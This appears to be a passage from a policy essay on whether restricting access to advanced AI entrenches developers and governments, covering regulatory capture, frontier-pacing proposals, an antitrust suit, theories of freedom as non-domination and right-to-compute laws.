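The simplest way for a restriction to entrench AI developers is to exempt them. If a licensing law didn't count in-house use as deployment, as the American state laws don't, a developer could use an unlicensed model internally. It could design products or plan its lobbying with the model while customers and competitors waited for permission. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If those employees are right, a ban on releasing such models would protect the public from misuse but leave the companies as the only users.

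Rules also cost money to follow, and much of the cost is the same for large and small companies. Suppose tests, audits and lawyers cost $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. Belfield replies that a rule based on training compute would affect only a few companies, and that compliance would be a small fraction of their development costs. This is a good reply as long as the threshold stays well above the compute that start-ups use.

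Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg measured a similar effect in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), a study of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They recorded the outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after enforcement began in May 2018. They measured concentration by adding up the squares of the vendors' market shares, so four equal firms score 0.25 and a monopoly scores 1.

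One week after enforcement of the GDPR began, websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained relative to other vendors. The GDPR does not mention either company, so a rule can help the largest firms even if it was not written for them. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. Requiring a licence to develop AI might have a more lasting effect, because a start-up that never got one would have nothing to sell, whereas websites could add small vendors back after the GDPR.

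Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, can make the advantage deliberate. The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule costs 100 million consumers $1 each and gives five firms $20 million each. The firms will hire lobbyists to defend it, but hardly any consumer will fight it to save $1. Stigler observed that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in any new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

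Howard expects an AI licensing board to attract people who want power, because it would decide who may build the world's most powerful technology. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replies that licensing doesn't necessarily lead to capture and that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. But a thriving industry isn't much evidence against capture, since firms that have captured their regulator should do well. The later history of the airlines is better evidence that capture can end. Congress opened the market to new carriers in 1978 and closed the airline board at the end of 1984. That took four decades, which might be much too long if AI keeps improving quickly.

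A regulator also depends on the developer for information. A company could exaggerate the danger of open-weight models to get its competitors banned, or play down a danger in its own model, and officials who can't examine the models would struggle to tell. Howard notes that this gives developers an advantage even over the governments that are supposed to constrain them. Placing outside evaluators in the company would help. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing so in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can later refuse them, so a legal right of access would be a better safeguard.

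### A lead that grows

A developer can use its best model to build the next one. Howard's examples of this in 2023 were fairly modest, such as Google using AI to design better neural networks and save energy in data centres. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. This makes Howard's second premise much more plausible than when he wrote it.

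Suppose a controller and everyone else start with equally capable models. The controller's capability doubles every 6 months because it uses its strongest model for research, while everyone else's doubles every 12. The last column shows what happens if, after the first year, a rule limits both to one doubling every 12 months.

| Years | Controller | Outsiders | Controller's lead | Lead with the rule |
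|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 8 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

Without the speed limit, the controller's lead grows to 8 to 1 after three years, while with it the lead stays at 2 to 1. The limit stops outsiders from falling further behind, but it doesn't help them catch up. If lawmakers waited three years to adopt it, it would preserve the 8 to 1 lead, so a speed limit does more to prevent entrenchment if it comes early.

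Delaying outsiders' access, unlike slowing their growth, doesn't always give the controller a growing advantage, even when the controller always gets the best model first. If the controller's doubling time were six months and outsiders got everything it had six months late, they would always be one doubling behind, and the controller's lead would stay at 2 to 1. With a three-month delay, the lead would be about 1.4 to 1. But this depends on steady progress. If the controller's doubling time fell to one month, a six-month delay would mean a lead of six doublings, or 64 to 1.

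A developer can also lead in capability without gaining control. One whose models write software eight times as well as its rivals' do might take over the software market and still obey a court order, because the police could enter its data centres. Armies have much more force than voters, but generals in established democracies obey elected governments, partly because a coup needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials, many of whom would refuse. If AI could do those people's work, a would-be ruler would need far fewer accomplices. Howard's third premise is therefore weak when applied to a company that only has a better product, but much stronger when applied to anyone whose AI runs the police, the army or the networks they depend on.

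### Restrictions that did not last, and some that did

A restriction can bind everyone, including whoever enforces it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires its members to destroy their arsenals and accept international inspections. The United States, which had one of the two largest stockpiles, finished destroying its declared weapons in 2023. No member may keep an arsenal for itself, so Howard's first premise is false of this restriction. A worldwide ban on training runs above a certain size would work the same way, because nobody would have the forbidden model. It would be much harder to agree on, since a powerful model, unlike nerve gas, can also help find medicines.

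Dividing control is another way to avoid entrenchment. Belfield proposes an international AI agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear facilities, to monitor national rules. Belfield also proposes an agreement that only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips. No company or government would then decide alone who could train a frontier model.

The nuclear comparison also supports Howard. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, and the same five countries still have that status. The treaty's original term was 25 years, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. It may well have prevented nuclear wars, but it also gave permanent legal recognition to the countries that tested first. A chip agreement could do the same for the countries that already make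 or own the best chips, unless it let others qualify on equal terms.

American controls on encryption are a counterexample to the claim that restricting access must entrench those in control. In the early 1990s, the government generally let companies export mass-market encryption programs only if their keys were short enough for its codebreakers to crack, while its own agencies used strong encryption. The government also had a technical lead and good reason to keep the rule. But software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, campaigners sued, and in January 2000 the government let companies export retail products with keys of any length after one technical review, except to a few embargoed countries.

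The controllers lost partly because being able to read messages did little to help them win a political argument in Washington, and partly because people abroad could get strong encryption elsewhere. A government that restricted every comparable AI model would face less of this pressure, especially if its own models helped it campaign. After the government lost the argument, the National Security Agency secretly worked to weaken commercial encryption, as documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed.

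An expiry date makes the people in control ask for their power again. England's press licensing ended in 1695 because the Commons didn't renew it. But lawmakers often renew such powers. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave American investigators wider access to business records until the end of 2005, and Congress kept extending that power until it lapsed in March 2020. An expiry date therefore helps only if the people who lost access can still influence the vote on renewal.

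These cases show that restricting access doesn't always entrench those in control. It is still plausible that restrictions usually do so when the rule exempts whoever controls it, gives one body the power to decide, and has no end date. By those criteria, the August framework looks more worrying than the June order, even though the order was harsher. The order hurt one of the leading developers and soon ended, while the framework favours the government and its chosen partners and has no known end date.

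### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Amodei wants Congress to restrict how developers train and use frontier AI internally, as well as what they release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, outlines five principles for a law on frontier AI. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models, and embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could also block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

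The remaining principle is a speed limit. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and an agency could extend this period. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The speed limit addresses the growing lead in the doubling example, because a developer would have to wait before using its best model for research. The effect would probably be small, though. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait. During the wait, the developer could also use the model for anything other than building frontier AI, so it could still gain a commercial or political advantage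 from having the model first.

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the many small companies that customise models for businesses can't. If each risk assessment cost $500,000, a laboratory that releases four models a year would pay $2 million a year. A company that customises 200 small models would pay $100 million if each one counted as a new frontier model.

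Whether each one counts depends on how Congress drafts the law. Sacks had attacked an earlier draft bill, written by Anthropic, that set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^25 training operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his estimate that the leading models use about 100 times as many. A fixed threshold also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, and Howard that it may have cost around $100 million, so a run of 10^25 would have cost roughly $50 million in 2023. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run would cost $12.5 million by 2027.

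Lawmakers could fix much of this by raising the threshold over time, as Belfield expects them to, and by exempting companies with low revenues, as New York's law does. Sacks seems open to something similar. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. However, VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter. Exempting more small developers to protect competition would leave more of that risk unaddressed.

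Even with exemptions, a captured agency that can block releases could approve the leading companies' models promptly and keep finding problems with a newcomer's. Amodei asks for a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of assessing risk is immature, but would still rather have the government make those judgements than the companies.

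Amodei's proposals would partly divide control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. If the federal agency were too lenient with Anthropic, a state or a jury could still act. But these checks wouldn't help a newcomer whose model the agency had wrongly blocked, because a state could only add restrictions. The newcomer would need a quick appeal to a court.

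Critics also have reason to compare the November essay with the leaked bill Anthropic had drafted, which would have concentrated more power in Washington than the essay recommends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

Amodei argues that voluntary restraint can't bind a competitor that refuses it. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) agrees that a race among a few unrestrained companies is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. But Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning that race, and doubts that the industry should police itself.

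In September Amodei had said that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. This matches the doubling example, because a rule that slows everyone equally keeps the leader in front. The speed limit protects Anthropic if its competitors were about to overtake it, but holds Anthropic back if its models would otherwise have pulled further ahead by improving themselves.

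Sacks's alternative doesn't clearly disperse power either. According to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he thinks that safety is up to developers and that alarm about AI is becoming a panic. Without a law, nobody could use a licensing board to exclude a start-up. But the same few companies would still decide which models to release and which to keep for themselves, and no outsider could overrule them.

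### The antitrust suit

Competing companies could also try to slow down by private agreement. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. They say the companies reached this agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less.

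They don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says the danger is leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. This argument concerns entrenchment as well as prices, because voters can replace lawmakers who adopt a bad speed limit but cannot vote on a contract between laboratories.

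The companies had not commented by the day after the filing, but their public statements suggest a defence. Amodei had acknowledged the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, which suggests he didn't think he had already made a deal. Altman wrote that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or legislation to begin providing confidence in its safety. That could mean each company improving its own safety, which is legal, or companies agreeing on a pace, which may not be.

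American antitrust law requires plaintiffs to show an agreement, and rivals who act alike or hold the same opinion haven't necessarily made one. The four executives who endorsed a slowdown on the same day named no common speed or starting date, though the timing looks suspicious. If plaintiffs prove an agreement, the companies may not be able to defend it by arguing that it made the public safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already chosen competition and only Congress could make an exception.

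A private slowdown would also be a poor way for the four companies to entrench themselves. If they slowed to one doubling every 12 months and an equally capable fifth developer kept doubling every 6, the fifth would be twice as capable as them after a year. They would therefore want a law that bound the fifth developer too. Both a cartel and companies that sincerely feared an accident would ask for that law, so lawmakers can't tell the companies' motives from the request alone. Lawmakers can learn more from whether the companies also accept limits on their own internal models and a quick appeal for any newcomer the regulator rejects.

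## Whether people are free when companies control access

If lawmakers set no rules about access to AI, companies still set their own. Opponents of state restrictions often assume that users are free if the state doesn't restrict them. In a 2026 manifesto, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for giving every person the ability to direct superintelligence and warned that too much government power over individuals could lead to a totalitarian state. Goodman (2026) objects in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that Zuckerberg treats government as the only real threat to freedom and expects people to trust companies like Meta. Whether a company can threaten freedom depends partly on what freedom is.

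### The kindly master

In "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described negative freedom as the area in which a person can act without others obstructing them. On this view, usually called freedom as non-interference, users lose no freedom when a company could withdraw a model but doesn't.

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, thinks this leaves out something important. A slave with a kindly master who lets him do whatever he likes faces no interference, but he can act as he wishes only as long as the master is willing. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, calls this domination, meaning that one agent can interfere in another's choices more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. He defines freedom as the absence of domination.

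The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that, on the non-interference view, a slave who gets better at pleasing his master becomes freer because he will suffer less interference. That seems wrong. Berlin had rejected a similar conclusion. He first tied freedom to people's desires but, as the libertarian Mises Institute recounts, gave this up because it implied that conditioning people to want less would free them. Pettit argued in 2011 that if people can't free themselves by giving up what they want, they can't do it by flattering whoever might stop them either.

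An AI company's customers have far less at stake than a slave, but some also depend on someone else's goodwill. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a maker of coding software, less than five days' notice before cutting off most of its direct access to Claude. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. On the non-interference view, Windsurf lost some freedom that month, if refusing to sell counts as interference. On Pettit's view, Windsurf had lacked freedom from the start, as had any other customer Anthropic could drop as easily. Some of these customers may now hesitate to compete with Anthropic, even if it never threatens them.

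### Whether refusing a service is interference

Any shop can refuse a customer, but hardly anyone thinks shops dominate the public. For Pettit, someone interferes with a person by removing, replacing or misrepresenting one of their options, or by credibly threatening to do so. Withdrawing a model removes an option, and Anthropic arguably misrepresented one when it secretly limited Fable 5's help with developing language models. A company that never releases a model is harder to accuse of interference, because people haven't lost anything they had.

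The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, thinks that interfering with someone means invading their body or property, or leaving them with worse choices than they are entitled to. On that account, a company that refuses someone access to a model interferes with them only if they were entitled to that access.

Pettit also narrows the complaint. He thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. These choices vary with technology, so using AI might become a basic liberty if people needed a capable model to find work or deal with public offices. But a choice counts as a basic liberty only if everyone can make it at the same time without taking away anyone else's basic liberties. Millions of people can use a model to write letters under that condition,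 but they can't all have working attack code without endangering hospitals. Pettit's theory therefore supports a claim to ordinary help much better than a claim to dangerous capabilities.

Kolodny also objects that Pettit's account makes domination inescapable, because any group of people could band together and interfere with someone. Pettit replies that only an agent that already exists, and knows it has the power to interfere, can dominate anyone. A country's bakers could conspire to starve a customer, but nobody has that power until they organise, whereas a company can already close a user's account.

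### The rules companies make

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave large technology and cybersecurity companies a preview of Claude Mythos, its most advanced model, and kept it from everyone else. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. The programme, called Project Glasswing, began with nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic later invited another 150 organisations, including power, water and health-care providers, from more than 15 countries, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

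*Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that Anthropic chose partners whose code, if successfully attacked, could lead to catastrophe. It estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, and Anthropic at least published its standard, while the US government has not published its criteria for trusted partners. But a small hospital could never meet Anthropic's standard, even if an attack could kill many of its patients.

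No government had ordered Anthropic to hold the model back, and none could have required it to give the hospital access. The company has kept later Mythos models restricted too. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says access to the previous version, Mythos 5.1, was limited to "a small set of vetted organizations". mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026) says only American organisations could get Mythos 5.1 in September. If so, joining the preview did not entitle a foreign utility to use its successor.

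Other company rules affect far more people. Developers write usage policies, revise them when they like, and close the accounts of people who break them, with no independent appeal. They also choose which countries to serve, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in China. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies anywhere in the world that were more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve.

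Price also keeps people out, regardless of whether they are dangerous. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each sold an ordinary plan for $20 a month and their largest individual plan for $200 a month. The larger plan came to $2,400 a year, about as much as Kenya's annual output per person. Companies have to charge something because running a model is expensive, but a student in Nairobi who can't pay is no more able to use it than one the company has banned.

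### Who owns the compute

Developers depend on other companies too. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get nearly all their compute from these large owners.

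Five owners are still far from a monopoly. If Google owned 25% and the other four owned 11.5% each, the squares of their shares would add up to about 0.12, roughly what they would be if eight or nine companies owned all the chips in equal shares. The shares also measure who owns the chips, not who uses them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI compute is probably used outside frontier labs, so a new developer with enough money could perhaps rent some of it.

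Some owners of the computers that run AI also have a stake in which AI companies succeed. Google and Meta build their own models, and Amazon both invests in Anthropic and supplies it. A supplier that competes with its customer, or invests in the customer's rival, has an extra reason to refuse to serve it. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of large cloud sites that found AI chips in only 33 countries. People elsewhere mostly depend on computers abroad, and foreign governments can give orders to the operators.

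Goodman considers controlling compute to be as powerful a tool of domination as keeping model weights secret. Publishing the weights of a very large model does little for people who can't get the chips to run it. This is less true of small models, which can run on a laptop.

### Private government

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argues in *Private Government* (2017) that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, so states aren't the only governments. For Anderson, a government is private if those in charge treat their decisions as none of the business of the people they govern. Anderson's main example is the American workplace, where employers can dismiss most workers for almost any reason, often including what they say off duty. Defenders of this system reply that workers can quit, which Anderson compares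 to saying that Mussolini was no dictator because Italians could emigrate.

The account fits AI users less well than workers. Anthropic doesn't tell its customers what to do all day, and someone who loses access doesn't usually lose an income. The account fits better when an employer or a hospital chooses the model for people. Maas argues in *Freedom in the Digital Age* that in sectors such as health care, developers can dominate a system's indirect users as well as its direct ones. A patient may be unable to switch developers, or even to find out which one the hospital uses.

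Anderson also explains why people came to associate markets with freedom. Adam Smith and other early supporters of free markets expected them to let many more people work for themselves instead of a master. Then the Industrial Revolution made large factories much cheaper to run than small workshops, and most people ended up working for somebody else. Similarly, if the best AI models always need enormous data centres, a free market in AI may leave most people as customers of a few companies.

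### The right to refuse

A libertarian would reply that companies can't imprison, tax or conscript anyone. A customer whom OpenAI turns away can try Anthropic, while someone who defies an export order can go to prison. The libertarian would add that owners have a right not to share what they own, so a company that withholds its model doesn't make anyone less free.

Nozick defended the last point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He argued that other people's actions always limit our choices but make a choice involuntary only if those people had no right to act as they did. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that, by this reasoning, a justly convicted murderer hasn't lost any freedom by going to prison. It is more natural to say that prison justifiably takes away the murderer's freedom. Likewise, a company's refusal can reduce a user's freedom even if the company has the right to refuse.

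Cohen also pointed out that owners rely on the state's force. If someone copied the weights of Mythos, Anthropic could sue and the police could arrest the thief. This protection may well be justified, since few companies would spend billions on a model that anybody could take. But even if a legislature passes no law on AI access, the state is still involved, because it enforces the laws that let companies exclude people.

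Nozick himself limited what owners may do. The owner of the only working waterhole in a desert can't charge whatever he likes, because his ownership would leave others worse off than if nobody owned it. A researcher who invents a drug may refuse to sell it, because nobody would have had the drug without her work. An AI model looks more like the drug, although developers train it on text millions of other people wrote. Compute looks a little more like the waterhole, because the chips and electricity one company buys are not available to others.

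A company's right to refuse customers can also protect the public from the state. Anthropic relied on that right when it refused to let the Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. If companies had to serve everyone with a lawful purpose, that would include the government.

### When customers can leave

Adam Smith observed in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a tradesman with a hundred customers owes something to them all but doesn't absolutely depend on any one of them. A user with a hundred equally good AI suppliers would be in much the same position.

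Pettit doubts that switching companies helps. His IAI essay on Google and Facebook, *The big brotherhood of digital giants is taking away our freedom*, discusses Nora, the wife in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose doting husband lets her do as she pleases but has legal power over her. Pettit writes that telling users they can change companies is like telling Nora she could leave her husband for another with the same power. This is a good argument about surveillance, because companies that depend on targeted advertising all have a reason to keep the power to target people. It is weaker about refusals, because a rival can make money by accepting the customer. For instance, the security researcher who couldn't pass OpenAI's checks got approval from Anthropic.

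Competing developers protect a customer's access better when they decide independently whom to serve. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of refusing a certain customer. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five refuse is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If there is also a 2% chance that government pressure or a shared blacklist makes all five refuse, the total chance rises to about 2%, which is 2,000 times as high.

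A student who wants help with an essay can easily leave an AI company, because several others offer the same help and switching takes minutes. A small open-weight model would probably be good enough too, and no company can withdraw it once it is on the student's laptop. Leaving is much harder for a hospital that has spent a year building one company's model into its software, because it would have to rebuild and retest everything.

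If only one or two companies have a top model for finding software flaws, a security engineer they turn away may have nowhere else to get one. Judging by Kimi K3's results in the British and American government tests, an open-weight model would be a poor substitute.

### A state too strong or too weak

Pettit wants the state to protect people from private domination, but in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) he calls the state a "two-edged sword" because it can also dominate them. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) describe this problem using the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies survive in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are about equally powerful. The corridor lies between a "despotic Leviathan", a state that suppresses society, and an "absent Leviathan", a state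 too weak to keep order or protect rights. Bullock and colleagues argue that AI as capable as skilled people could push a country out of the corridor on either side.

AI could make a state despotic by making it cheap to watch people. Lawmakers have often written strict laws expecting officials to enforce them loosely. For example, drivers regularly roll through stop signs at empty junctions, and the police mostly let them. But in 2022 the US road-safety regulator secured a recall of Tesla's self-driving software for doing the same. Enough AI would let a government enforce every minor rule against everyone with few officials. Reserving the strongest models for the state would make this more likely.

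The state could instead become too weak if private groups adopted AI faster than governments did. These groups could use it to hide money, invent identities, manipulate elections or organise insurgencies, and officials might not keep up. A hospital under attack would then have to rely on a company for protection. Project Glasswing already partly resembles this situation, since Anthropic decided which organisations could search their code with its best model before attackers had anything similar. Bullock and colleagues accept that public safety may justify limiting who can use some capabilities, as it does in biotechnology.

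Their framework has a gap, however, because it weighs the state against society as a whole. A powerful AI company counts as part of society, but making it stronger doesn't necessarily make anyone else stronger. A government and five companies could balance each other while ordinary people had little power over any of them. The government and the companies could also work together, which would be worse.

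### What private control has to justify

When a society rejects state control of a hosted model, it often leaves control with the company that hosts it. If Congress barred the government from restricting Mythos, Anthropic would still decide who could use it. That may be better, because a lenient company can leave people freer to act than a strict law does, even when the law is under proper democratic control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people would want to live under rules that governed every detail of their lives, however fairly officials applied them.

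A company that controls something people need has to justify its power, and it can't do so just by pointing out that nobody had to buy its product. Philosophers who share Pettit's view disagree about how much it must do. Some think power stops being arbitrary when it is reliably constrained by rules that everyone knows. A company could meet that standard with published criteria and independent appeals, as long as it couldn't drop them when they became inconvenient. Others think the people subject to a power must control it themselves, which would require laws that users can influence as voters.

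In *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) take the more demanding view, which they call power-sharing liberalism. They argue that technology should advance human flourishing, and that people can't flourish without autonomy. They take autonomy to include helping to make the rules one lives under as well as being left alone. They think it also requires economic power, so they want owners of capital to share more of that power with workers. They don't want the state to take over markets, but they think it has left too much of the governance of technology to profit-maximising companies.

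The word "flourishing" is a weak point, because a government that required every model to promote flourishing would have to define it, which would come close to establishing official values. The emphasis on autonomy partly answers this objection, since people who help make the rules can still disagree about how to live. That emphasis also leaves room for companies to run their own services, and for measures such as public computing that would make people less dependent on those companies.

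How much a company owes its users should depend on how easily they can leave. Anthropic owes a student who can switch in minutes little more than a refund. If it cuts off a hospital that has built its defences around Claude, it owes the hospital a reason, enough time to find a replacement, and an appeal to someone who doesn't work for Anthropic.

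## What a freedom-based alternative would have to provide

A right to notice and appeal helps a hospital that already uses a model, but not people who never had access. Critics of access rules want to start from a presumption of access, under which people may use any capability unless whoever wants to restrict it proves that the restriction is necessary. A government could still restrict a model, but not when the evidence was unclear.

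Whether a presumption of access is wise depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose testing can't settle whether 100 new capabilities are dangerous, and five of them are. A presumption of restriction would withhold the 95 harmless ones along with the five dangerous ones, while a presumption of access would release them all. If losing a harmless capability does one unit of harm, releasing everything is better as long as each dangerous capability does less than 19 units (95 ÷ 5). A presumption of access therefore makes sense for dangers such as spam and petty fraud, but much less sense for a capability that might help someone start a pandemic, where a government should be able to act on weaker evidence.

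### A right not to be stopped and a right to be supplied

Free speech is mostly a right not to be stopped. The government may not close a newspaper, but it doesn't have to buy anyone a printing press. Schooling is a right to be given something, because the state has to provide the teacher. A student in Nairobi who can't afford $20 a month for a model isn't being stopped from using one, so only the second kind of right would help.

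Reslan, Malfacini and Chen (2026) argue in *Access to Generative AI* that a new technology usually begins as a privilege, and that access to it becomes a right once people who lack it can't take a meaningful part in society.

That test needs a limit, though. In much of rural America it is hard to keep a job without a car, but the state still licenses drivers and doesn't provide cars. People also need fairly little to take part. Someone who has to answer a court letter needs a competent model but not the newest one, and certainly doesn't need working attack code. So the argument supports providing ordinary help, at a standard that rises as other people's models improve.

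Some governments and commentators already describe AI as a right. *South Korea Made Generative AI a Citizen's Right* (Bordoloi, 2026) says South Korea treats AI as a basic right instead of a luxury. Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right* proposes a "Right to AI" made up of compute, public benefit, choice, literacy, improvement and safety. It also asks governments for faster planning decisions on data centres and purchasing rules that extend beyond long-established suppliers, so the proposal would benefit AI companies as well as users.

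A right to be supplied with AI is also harder to give to everyone than a right to be left alone, which a state can extend to a billion people about as easily as to a million. Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* that AI runs on finite and unevenly distributed energy and computing. A state that supplies everyone therefore has to decide how much each person gets.

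### Right-to-compute laws

In April 2025, Montana became the first American state to pass a law protecting people against government restrictions on computing, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), any government restriction on people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". An interest is compelling only if it is of the highest order in protecting the public and the government can't achieve it by less restrictive means. Computational resources include almost anything that processes information, from chips and sensors to software and online services.

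Legislators listed four examples of compelling interests:

- making operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure write a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly spreads deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content
- preventing nuisances from data centres

The list isn't exhaustive, so a court could presumably add cyberattacks and pathogens. The infrastructure duty is mild, since an operator only has to write its policy, and can do so after deploying the system. An earlier version of the bill would have required a way to shut the system down.

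Montana's test is close to strict scrutiny, which American courts apply to laws that restrict speech because of its content. *The Right to Compute*, an essay in favour of the Act, contrasts it with the "rational basis" test used for most economic laws, under which a judge upholds a law if there is any conceivable reason for it, even one the legislature never considered. If Montana banned AI tools that find software flaws, the state would have to provide evidence that the ban was necessary and that no narrower law would work. ALEC Action promotes similar laws in other states, and its *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* says this "flips that burden onto the government".

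The Act protects AI users less than its name suggests. It binds only state and local government, so it would not have stopped the federal export order of June 2026, and a company such as Anthropic may still turn away a hospital in Montana. Because the Act covers only lawful purposes, the legislature might be able to avoid the test by making a purpose unlawful. The Act is also an ordinary statute, which a later legislature can repeal or override.

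A constitutional amendment would be much harder to undo, but New Hampshire's House rejected one by voice vote on 7 January 2026 (LegiScan, *NH CACR6*, 2026). The House passed an ordinary bill in March, and the Senate sent it for further study in May (New Hampshire General Court, *relative to the right to compute*, 2026). A similar bill in Ohio has cleared a committee but not the full House (Ohio House, *House Bill 392*).

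In practice, Montana's Act mostly restrains cities and counties. When a company proposed a 5,000-acre data centre in Yellowstone County, more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require that two-thirds of the county's voters approve any such project. *How Montana's 'Right to Compute Act' stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) reports that county officials were unsure whether they could regulate the project, and quotes the commission's chair, Mark Morse, as saying, "We don't know what we have the power to do."

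A court may soon clarify this. In October 2026 the city of Missoula broadened its definition of a data centre to close what city staff called a loophole (Weiss, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*). A local company, CubCloud AI, sued on 4 November because the new zoning rules prevent it from expanding. Its lawyers argue that a blanket ban isn't narrowly tailored to problems such as noise, light and pollution (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). They have a point, since a city could set a noise limit instead. But people in Missoula can use a model that runs in another state, so the case is much more about a business's use of land than about anyone's access to AI. If the company wins, residents will lose some of their say over what gets built near them.

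### Putting a capable model within reach

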